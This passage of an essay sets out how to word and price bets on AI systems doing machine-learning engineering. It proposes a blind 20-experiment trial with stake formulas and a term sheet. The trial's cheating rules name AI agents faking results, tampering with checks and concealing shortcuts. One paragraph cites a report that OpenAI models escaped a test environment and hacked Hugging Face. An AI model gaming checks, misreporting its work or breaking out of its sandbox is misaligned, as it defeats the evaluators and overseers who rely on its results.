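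Traders can dispute a verdict when they think the judge applied a test that wasn't in the criteria, as happened with Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* The question described a loop of work that a new graduate might do: take a task in plain language, edit the code, write tests, submit the changes and discuss them with managers. The creator resolved it as "no" in January 2026, saying that handing Claude Code a junior developer's workload and reviewing the result was not yet useful. A trader objected that the criteria didn't mention usefulness to the creator. The creator replied that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification, and that the market price was in line with the verdict.

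The trader had the better argument, because a price partly reflects guesses about how the creator will rule and so can't independently confirm the ruling. The question also lacked a human baseline. One participant had spent over $200 trying to get Claude to build a project and failed, but nobody could answer when the objector asked how many new graduates would have managed it with the same feedback.

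Another creator, Grugett, did run a fresh test for *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*. He wanted an agent to build small features "fairly reliably" in under 30 minutes each. When the market closed, he gave Claude Code one feature to build, and it succeeded. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing.

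The most tightly worded Manifold question is *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* It requires a score above 1.27 on RE-Bench, where the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, and uses the website AI Digest as its source. The AI may not spend more on computing than a person would earn for equally good work. It may make several attempts and keep the best, since the human experts could see their scores too. If the answers leaked into training, the score is adjusted or disqualified. A judge could apply most of these criteria in an afternoon, but they cover only seven automatically scored tasks, which is narrower than the title suggests.

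### What "autonomous" left open

Whether OpenAI met its goal of building a research intern can depend on one word, "autonomous". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* describes Sam Altman's original goal as an intern-level research assistant. In March 2026 The Decoder described the goal as an autonomous intern, and Hvylya, citing an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote of a system that could handle small research problems by itself. When OpenAI announced success in September, it defined the system as working "under human direction".

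FutureSearch, the forecasting company, then had to estimate whether the announcement met a milestone that required an autonomous system, and put the probability at 43%. The announcement had already happened, so almost all of the uncertainty was about whether it qualified. An assistant that works under direction could satisfy Altman's wording without meeting the milestone's stricter requirement.

"Autonomous" could mean that nobody edits the code, that nobody sends the AI a message after it starts, or that nobody chose its task. A claim about implementation should require only the first two, since somebody else has already chosen the experiment. It should list what people may and may not do instead of using the word "autonomous".

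### Four kinds of test

Most claims about AI and engineers rely on a benchmark score, a new trial, a company's statement or employment figures. Any of these can lead a judge to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

| Test | How AI could pass while companies still need engineers | How AI could fail after companies stop needing them |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Tasks have automatic scores, or answers leaked into training | Faulty graders hold scores down, or nobody tests the best system |
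| Fresh trial | Tasks are shorter and clearer than the job | Specifications are unclear, or the best system is unavailable |
| Company statement | The company picks a convenient definition | The company keeps quiet for commercial or political reasons |
| Employment figures | A funding crisis or a change of job titles empties the category | The company keeps its engineers for new work |

Benchmark results are quick and inexpensive to check, but a high score may not mean that AI can replace engineers. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-Bench rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still employed engineers after that, so someone who bet in 2023 on AI replacing engineers, with 90% on this test as the criterion, would have won the bet even though the replacement hadn't happened. Short criteria also miss foreseeable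 problems. Manifold's *What year will the first AI exceed 80% on MLE-bench?* excludes systems explicitly trained on the test set, but leaves open whether a model that saw the answers by accident would count.

Company statements draw on the real work, but Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded itself. A company can also decline to announce anything. FutureSearch gives a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its own thresholds for automating machine-learning research by the end of 2027, but a bet on that depends partly on what Google chooses to publish.

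Many things besides AI affect employment figures, even though they seem closest to the question. Amodei has argued that when Claude writes 90% of the code "you need just as many software engineers", perhaps more, because each one achieves more (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*). Job titles are an even worse measure, because a company can change them without dismissing anyone. Research engineers are especially hard to count because many also do research.

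A fresh trial costs the most, but it is the only one of the four options whose tasks, rules and grading the bettors control. It can test whether AI implements experiments without help, which is the work at issue here. Of the three meanings of "replace", it covers only task parity, because it can't test whether a company would let its staff go.

### A claim built on a fresh trial

The claim below leaves the deadline blank. The arbiter is a person whom both bettors accept.

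> Before [deadline], one AI system will correctly complete at least 16 of 20 unpublished machine-learning experiments from written specifications, with no person writing or editing its code.

1. Tasks: Each bettor names a research engineer with at least five years' experience, and those two choose a third. None of them may work for an AI developer or bet on the result. Each writes ten specifications for experiments that nobody has published and that should take an engineer about three working days. Each bettor may strike out three of the 30, and the arbiter draws 20 of the rest by lot.
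2. Content: A specification states the question, the data, the comparison to make and the results to report. It contains no expected result and no scoring program. At least ten of the 20 experiments must build on an existing project of more than 50,000 lines, and at least five must train one model across several processors. The arbiter redraws until the set meets both conditions.
3. Systems: The bettor who says "yes" nominates one system, including the software around the model. The public must be able to buy it, or its developer must let the arbiter run it. Nobody may change it after the arbiter opens the specifications.
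4. Human help: Nobody may write or edit the system's code, choose between its attempts or advise it. The system may put three questions about each experiment to the specification's author. The arbiter may restart equipment that fails through no fault of the system.
5. Limits: Each experiment may take five days and $3,600 of AI use at list prices. The arbiter supplies the processors for the experiments themselves.
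6. Baseline: Paid engineers do the same 20 experiments, one engineer to each, over the same five days and with the same processors and the same right to ask questions. They receive 24 hours' pay per experiment and may use any AI tools they like. If they pass fewer than 16, the trial is void and the bettors take back their stakes.
7. Grading: Two research engineers grade each submission without knowing who produced it, and a third settles disagreements. A submission passes if the code carries out the specified experiment, its main numbers reappear on a fresh machine, its conclusion follows from them and it survives the hidden checks. A sound experiment with a disappointing result passes.
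8. Hidden checks: Before the trial, each author gives the arbiter at least three tests for silent faults in that experiment.
9. Cheating: A system cheats if it invents a result, tampers with a check, copies another submission or conceals a shortcut. That experiment counts as a failure. A system that cheats on three experiments, or breaks into any computer, fails the whole trial. A bettor who helps a system to cheat forfeits the bet.
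10. One trial: The bettor who says "yes" may call one trial, at any time before the deadline. If that bettor never calls it, "no" wins.
11. Money: Before the bet begins, a sponsor with no stake in the result, and which doesn't develop AI, sets aside the full cost.

The hidden checks are the main difference between this trial and existing benchmarks. An author might leave copies of some test examples in the training data and check whether the report mentions them. For an experiment that sorts images into ten equally common classes, the arbiter can shuffle all the labels and rerun the submitted code. With no pattern left to learn, the model should be right about 10% of the time, and a much higher score means that test answers leaked into training. The arbiter can also supply artificial data on which the new method is certain to help. If the code shows no benefit there, it must be broken. To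 catch a fault like SmolLM3's, the arbiter can train a small model once on a single processor and once across two, then compare the results.

Keeping the graders blind will be difficult because they may recognise the style of AI code. METR warns in its work on Anthropic's output that AI code is often longer than a person's code for the same job. Running every submission through the same formatting program helps a little. Using the hidden checks to decide as much as possible helps more, because their results don't depend on who the grader thinks wrote the code.

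The engineers are allowed to use AI because many would refuse to take part otherwise, as METR found in its second trial, and because few still work without it. Their results are therefore a poor measure of unaided human ability, but they are included only to show that a competent person can do the experiments from these specifications under these limits. They start on the same day as the AI system so that a specification can't leak from an engineer's chatbot into that system's training.

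The spending limit equals the engineer's pay at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first trial. This limit is unlikely to exclude capable systems, because Kirgis and colleagues allowed their agents $3,000 for six days and two of the three left much of it unspent.

Only one system may enter, and the "yes" bettor takes the risk that the best one is unavailable. Bettors who believe an AI company has a better model in-house will dislike this rule. The alternative is to have judges guess how a secret model would have done, as the feasibility clause in the Marcus–Brundage bet might require.

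The rule against breaking into computers addresses a real risk. Engadget reports that OpenAI's models had already escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Up to two lesser cheats are allowed because the arbiter will sometimes have to decide whether an agent faked a number or made a mistake, and one doubtful ruling shouldn't settle the whole bet. An experiment with a faked or mistaken number still counts as a failure.

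At $150 an hour, the engineers would cost $72,000. Thirty specifications at eight hours each add $36,000. If two graders each spend three hours on each of 40 submissions, that adds another $36,000, and the AI system may use up to $72,000. The total is $216,000 before the cost of processors, over ten times the larger stake in the Marcus–Brundage bet. Two private bettors would be foolish to pay this. A research institute might, since the result would interest many other people. Alternatively, 50 pairs of bettors could share one trial at $4,320 a pair.

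### How often the trial picks the wrong winner

Twenty experiments are a small sample, so luck can beat ability. If a system has the same chance p of passing each experiment, and one result doesn't affect another, its chance of passing at least 16 is

P = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 16 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 experiments succeed. For a system with a true success rate of 70%, the chances of exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 successes are 13.0%, 7.2%, 2.8%, 0.7% and 0.1%, so the chance of at least 16 is about 24%. The table compares this threshold with a stricter one and with a trial twice as long.

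| True success rate | At least 16 of 20 | At least 17 of 20 | At least 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 70% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| 80% | 63% | 41% | 59% |
| 90% | 96% | 87% | 98% |

If the bettors regard a 90% success rate as good enough to replace engineers and 70% as too low, the trial rejects a good system 4% of the time and accepts a poor one 24% of the time. Requiring 17 successes cuts the second error to 11% but raises the first to 13%. Doubling the number of experiments reduces both errors, at about twice the cost. The bettors should accept that any version of the trial will be close to a coin toss for a system with a success rate of exactly 80%.

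Chance also affects the engineers' results. If their true success rate is 90%, they will void the trial 4% of the time, rising to 37% if their true rate is 80%. The specifications therefore have to be clear enough for competent people to meet nearly all of them.

The claim allows only one system and one trial because repeated attempts would invalidate these error rates. A 70% system that could take the trial three times would pass at least once 56% of the time. If five such systems each took it once, at least one would pass 74% of the time.

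Grading mistakes also affect the result. If graders fail 5% of sound experiments and pass 10% of faulty ones, a system with a true success rate of 90% appears to succeed 86.5% of the time. Its chance of passing the trial falls from 96% to 88%.

The formula is also valid only if the difficulty of the tasks is fixed. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of one author's experiments and 60% of another's, and a coin toss decides which of them writes the whole trial. The system still averages 70%, but its chance of passing rises from 24% to 34%, because drawing the easier author raises that chance by more than drawing the harder one lowers it. With three authors and a random draw, one person's idea of a three-day experiment has less influence on who wins.

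## Setting the date, the odds and the payment

Once two people have a claim that a judge can settle, they need odds that both consider favourable. A bettor's break-even probability is their own stake divided by the total pot. A bettor who thinks their chance of winning is higher than that expects to gain.

In their bet on ten AI tasks, Brundage risked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so Brundage needed a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000/22,000) and Marcus needed only 9%. Marcus could sensibly have accepted the bet whether he thought his chance was 15% or 99%, so he and Brundage warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

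The same rule applies to larger bets. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager on whether, by the end of 2033, US output per person will rise within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 against $240,000, so they break even on average if their chance of winning is 20%.

A bet suits both sides only if its break-even probability lies between their own estimates. A 2022 post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within about three to seven years at more than 30%. In response, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* offered $1,000 against $3,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen by 2030. The events included high benchmark scores and a robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher. Anyone taking the other side had to be 75%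 confident that two or more would happen, and a reader objected that someone who had said 30% had no reason to accept. The reply was that the seven events fell well short of dangerous AI, so the post implied a much higher probability for them. Changing the odds could not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides were arguing about different events.

### Stakes for two people with different medians

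Suppose that in December 2026, Ada's median date for a claim about research code to come true is mid-2028, 1.5 years away, and Ben's is mid-2031, 4.5 years away. Mid-2028 was also Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's April update.

A median doesn't determine the probability for any other date. The simplest assumption is that the event has the same chance of happening in each year, if it hasn't happened already. The probability that it happens within T years, for someone with a median of m years, is then

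P = 1 − 2^(−T/m)

For a deadline at the end of 2029, T is 3. Ada's probability is 1 − 2^(−2) = 75%, and Ben's is 1 − 2^(−0.67) = 37%.

The midpoint is 56%, so Ada stakes $56 and Ben stakes $44 of every $100 in the pot. By her own beliefs, Ada expects to gain 0.75 × 44 − 0.25 × 56 = $19. By his, Ben expects to gain 0.63 × 56 − 0.37 × 44 = $19. A commenter on *Even Odds*, a post about setting stakes, explains that betting at the average of two probabilities always gives both sides the same expected gain.

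Averaging also rewards lying. If Ada claims that her probability is 50%, the midpoint falls to 43.5% and her expected gain rises from $19 to $31.50. Ben still expects to gain $6.50, so he may not notice the lie. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* works through a similar case.

*Even Odds* solves this by making the size of the bet depend on how far apart the two people are. If p is Ada's probability that she wins, q is Ben's probability that he wins, and neither will risk more than d dollars, then

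Ada's stake = d(p² − (1 − q)²)

Ben's stake = d(q² − (1 − p)²)

With a limit of $100, Ada stakes about $43 and Ben $33, at the same odds as before but in a smaller pot. Each expects to gain about $14. If Ada now claims 50%, the stakes shrink to $11 and $15, and her expected gain falls to $8. The method produces smaller bets than people expect, and one commenter who had used it with a group reported that two members refused to use it again for that reason. It also fails if people can lie about their limits or make further bets with the money left over.

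The assumption of a constant yearly chance matters more than the choice between these methods. It gives Ada an 11% probability that the claim will come true within three months, which is hard to believe when a trial alone could take that long to organise. A more plausible curve starts near zero and lets the yearly chance grow in proportion to the time that has passed:

P = 1 − 2^(−(T/m)²)

The medians stay the same, but Ada's probability for the first three months drops to 2%.

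| Deadline (end of year) | Ada, constant chance | Ben, constant chance | Ada, rising chance | Ben, rising chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 37% | 14% | 27% | 3% |
| 2028 | 60% | 27% | 71% | 13% |
| 2029 | 75% | 37% | 94% | 27% |
| 2030 | 84% | 46% | 99% | 42% |
| 2031 | 90% | 54% | Over 99% | 58% |

For 2029, the rising curve gives 94% and 27%. The stakes become $60 and $40, so the odds barely change, but each person's expected gain rises to $34 because Ada and Ben now disagree much more. On both curves, their disagreement is largest at or very near 2029, which makes it a good deadline for a single bet.

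Ada and Ben also have to account for the trial that settles the claim, since a good system can fail it and a poor one can pass. Suppose Ada's 75% and Ben's 37% are their estimates of the chance that a system with a true success rate of 90% will exist by the deadline, and that otherwise the best system will have a rate of 70%. If the trial requires 16 successes out of 20, the first system passes 96% of the time and the second 24%. Ada then puts her chance of winning at 78%, and Ben puts it at 51%. Ada's fair stake becomes $64 and Ben's $36, and each expects to gain only $14 because the outcome depends more on luck.

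### One deadline, several deadlines or a payment for each year of error

With one deadline, Ada wins the same amount whether the claim comes true in 2027 or on the last day of 2029, and loses the bet if it comes true a day later. Two other structures make the payment depend on when the claim comes true.

In the first, each person names a date and pays the other $15 for every year that date is off. In the second, they make a separate bet on each of the five deadlines in the table, using the *Even Odds* formula with a limit of $30 per bet. The next table shows what Ada would gain or lose if she and Ben each assumed a constant yearly chance and named their median date.

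| Claim comes true in December of | One deadline | $15 per year of error | Five deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | +$44 | +$45 | +$46 |
| 2028 | +$44 | +$30 | +$32 |
| 2029 | +$44 | $0 | +$12 |
| 2030 | −$56 | −$30 | −$11 |
| 2031 | −$56 | −$45 | −$34 |
| Later, or never | −$56 | −$45 | −$56 |

The payment for each year of error is equivalent to a series of small even-odds bets, one on every date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A bettor does best by naming their median, the date they think the event is equally likely to come before or after. The date they name shows nothing else about their beliefs, so someone who is certain that the event will happen by 2032 and someone who gives it a 10% chance of taking until 2070 could name the same one.

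If the payment grew with the square of the error, the best date for each bettor to name would be the mean of their forecast. Assuming a constant yearly chance, Ada's mean is 2.2 years away and Ben's is 6.5. But a forecast that allows for the event never happening has no finite mean, so such a bet would need a cut-off date.

The five deadlines reveal the most about forecasters' whole distributions, because forecasters have to state five probabilities and lose expected money by misstating any of them. Adding a 2040 deadline would also test their beliefs about the distant future.

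*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) extends this kind of scoring to groups. Each person puts in a wager and states a probability. After the event, people whose squared error was below the group's wager-weighted average get back more than they put in. Nobody can lose more than their wager or gain by splitting it among false names. The method rewards honesty only if people don't change their minds when they see others bet, though the bias is small in a large group. Ben and Ada don't need this method, but a research institute that paid for a trial could use it to let dozens of people bet on the result.

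However, betting on several deadlines works badly when a trial has to settle each one. Five yearly trials would cost over $1 million and give a poor system five chances to pass by luck. Ada and Ben would do better to bet on a single deadline and publish their probabilities for the other years.

Remmelt and Marcus published their own estimates of Remmelt's chance of winning in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt put it at roughly one in four. Marcus (not Gary Marcus) put it at about 4%, mostly because one of the companies they had chosen might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil. No money depends on these estimates, so they are weaker evidence than the odds, but they give each bettor's own probability, which readers can't work out from the odds alone.

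### Interest, default and the value of later money

The cheapest way to arrange a bet is to set no money aside and trust the loser to pay. *Long Term Bets* (2019) describes its author's usual practice, which is just to confirm the terms by email with people he trusts. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* also relies on trust, although one person could owe $200,000. Its terms adjust the payments for inflation, and everyone can keep their money invested until the bet ends.

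Strangers need somebody to hold the stakes, which costs them investment income. If Ada's own investments would earn three percentage points a year more than the escrow account, locking up $56 for three years costs her about $5 of her $19 expected gain. *A website to create bets with strangers* offers an arbiter for $5, but it annuls any bet with a deadline after 2028, so Ada and Ben couldn't use it. Its arbiter usually reads ambiguous wording in favour of the person who accepted the bet, which gives whoever wrote the terms a reason to be clear.

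Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, collects equal stakes in advance and gives the winnings and half the investment income to charity. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* compares this with investing the money in a charitable fund. A bettor breaks even on a six-year bet at 60% confidence and on a 32-year bet at 90%. These figures assume a 7% annual return, at which a three-year bet needs 55% confidence to break even. Ada is 75% sure of winning and Ben is 63% sure, so both exceed that threshold, but equal stakes would give Ada most of the expected gain.

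Bettors can have less at risk than their stated stakes when the money goes to charity. Marcus and Brundage have both pledged to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the winner only gets to choose the charity. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity does half as much good as his own, he has only half as much at risk, though his break-even probability is still 91%.

Money paid after an upheaval may also be worth less to the winner. Suppose Ada thinks a dollar will be worth half as much to her if she wins, because AI will already have changed the economy or because she wanted to spend the money on preventing harm before that happened. Her $44 prize is worth $22 to her, so her expected gain falls from $19 to $2.50 and her break-even probability rises from 56% to 72%. She would refuse the bet if a dollar of winnings were worth less than about 42 cents to her, even though her forecast hadn't changed.

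Paying in advance avoids this. Ben gives Ada $44 now, and she pays him $100 plus interest at the end of 2029 if the claim has not come true. Ada can spend the $44 while it is worth most to her. Each still expects to gain $19, before interest, given their own beliefs.

In the best-known example, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 in January 2017 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Doubling in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan regards the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates will stay below that. If he could earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, he would break even with a 65% chance of being repaid. The odds are weak evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs, since he wrote that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong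 view of his.

Advance payment makes the late forecaster a lender. Caplan's readers pointed out that either side might forget the bet, and that Yudkowsky's ability to pay could change as AI developed. The terms make Yudkowsky's heirs responsible if they inherit more than $200 from him. In Ada and Ben's bet, Ben expects to lose money if the risk that Ada defaults is above 30%. He could ask her for collateral, but if she has to lock away $100 to receive $44, she has less to spend than before.

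The problem is smaller when the bet is on a more modest claim. One reader suggested advance payment for Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, but a bettor on the other side wasn't worried about the details. He expected frightening progress by the deadline but thought ordinary life would continue, and the amount was too small to affect him much. The economy should also still be recognisable after a successful trial of research code, so escrow is good enough for Ada and Ben. For a bet on a Superhuman AI Researcher, Ben should pay in advance.

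Some bettors want to settle before the deadline. Tamay (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, proposes that after a few years both people report their current probabilities to an intermediary, and either can then end the bet at the average of the two. Suppose Ada and Ben do this after one year, when the claim hasn't come true and neither has changed their estimate of its constant yearly chance. With two years left, their probabilities are 60% and 27%, which average 43%. The original price was 56%, so Ada pays Ben $13 for every $100 in the pot. To discourage lying, each must accept a further bet at the odds they report.

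A commenter objected that one side could profit from the original odds even if nobody learned anything new. If Ada had bargained Ben down to a price of 40% at the start, an honest report the next day would average 56% and earn her $16. Letting the loser concede is simpler. Barnett conceded his bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the earlier of the deadlines they had offered.

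### Pauses, unreleased models and missing evidence

Many of the early forecasts for automated research assume that nobody substantially slows AI development, a condition bettors can't ignore after the events of 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training again in September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

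A delay of a few weeks hardly matters to a three-year bet. Losing six weeks of progress would lower Ada's probability for the end of 2029 from 75% to 74%, but losing a year would lower it to 60%. During an open-ended pause, nobody can know whether it will last weeks or years.

Suppose Ada's 75% forecast assumes no major slowdown. She gives a slowdown a 25% chance, and thinks the claim would have a 30% chance of coming true if one happened. Her overall probability is then 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 30%, or about 64%. If she stakes $56 against $44 on a bet that stands even if there is a slowdown, she expects to gain about $8, not the $19 she would expect at 75%. If she thought a slowdown was more than 42% likely, she would expect to lose money on the bet, even if she still believed her 75% forecast.

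Ada can accept the lower probability and bet at different odds, or the terms can cover a slowdown. The terms should extend the deadline by the length of any pause and cancel the bet only if the pause lasts more than a year. If every pause cancelled the bet, a short one in late 2029 could save Ada from a bet she had almost lost. The terms must also define a pause by something both people can observe, such as a law or public agreement that stops several leading companies from training new models. Otherwise Ada could call any disappointing year a pause.

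The trial excludes models that the arbiter can't run, so Ada should allow for this when she sets the odds. If companies keep their best models private for six months, she effectively has 2.5 years instead of three, and her probability falls from 75% to 69%.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* has the bettors choose an arbiter only if a dispute arises. By then each side will know which ruling it needs, so they may never agree on one. Its other rules for close results are much better. If growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the official third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. Ada and Ben should name their arbiter and two reserves at the start. If the arbiter withdraws, the bet should be cancelled only if no replacement is available. Otherwise, a losing bettor could gain by driving the arbiter out.

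Bettors can't fully check redacted evidence. A judge who relied on METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic, for example, would have to trust METR's conclusion. The bettors could appoint an inspector who signs a confidentiality agreement and answers one written question, but the loser couldn't check the answer. A trial requires less trust because the arbiter can ignore anything that either bettor isn't allowed to read, and can fail an experiment if the developer withholds logs that the graders need to check it for cheating.

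### A term sheet

These terms use the constant yearly chance and a pot of $10,000. They assume that both bettors have already allowed for the trial's errors and the delay before companies release new models.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Parties | Ada bets yes and Ben bets no. Neither works for an AI developer. |
| Claim | One AI system passes the 20-experiment trial described in the attached rules. |
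| Deadline | Ada may call one trial, on or before 31 December 2029. The system must be ready on the day she calls it. The result counts even if grading ends later. |
| Stakes | Ada stakes $5,600 and Ben $4,400. Ada breaks even at 56% and Ben at 44%. |
| Payment | A named escrow agent holds both stakes in short-term US government debt. The winner receives the pot and the interest, less fees, within 30 days of the ruling. |
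| Settlement | Ada wins if the system passes. Ben wins if it fails or if Ada calls no trial in time. Either may concede early. Later evidence doesn't reopen the bet. |
| Pause | A pause is a law, treaty or public agreement that stops at least two of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from training new frontier models for 90 days or more. The deadline moves back by its length. A company's own decision to pause doesn't count. |
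| Unreleased models | The trial rules decide which systems may enter. Company statements about other systems don't count. |
| Arbiter | The parties name one arbiter and two reserves, in order, before they pay. A replacement keeps all earlier rulings. |
| Evidence | The arbiter uses only evidence that both parties may read in full. An experiment fails if its developer withholds code or logs that the graders need. |
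| Cancellation | The bet is void if pauses total more than a year before a system passes, the paid engineers pass fewer than 16 experiments, the sponsor's money is unavailable, or all three arbiters withdraw and the parties can't agree on another within 30 days. Each party then recovers their stake and its interest, less half the fees. |
| Death | Each party's heirs take over their side of the bet. |
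| Public record | Ada and Ben publish their probabilities for the end of each year from 2027 to 2031. No money depends on these figures. |
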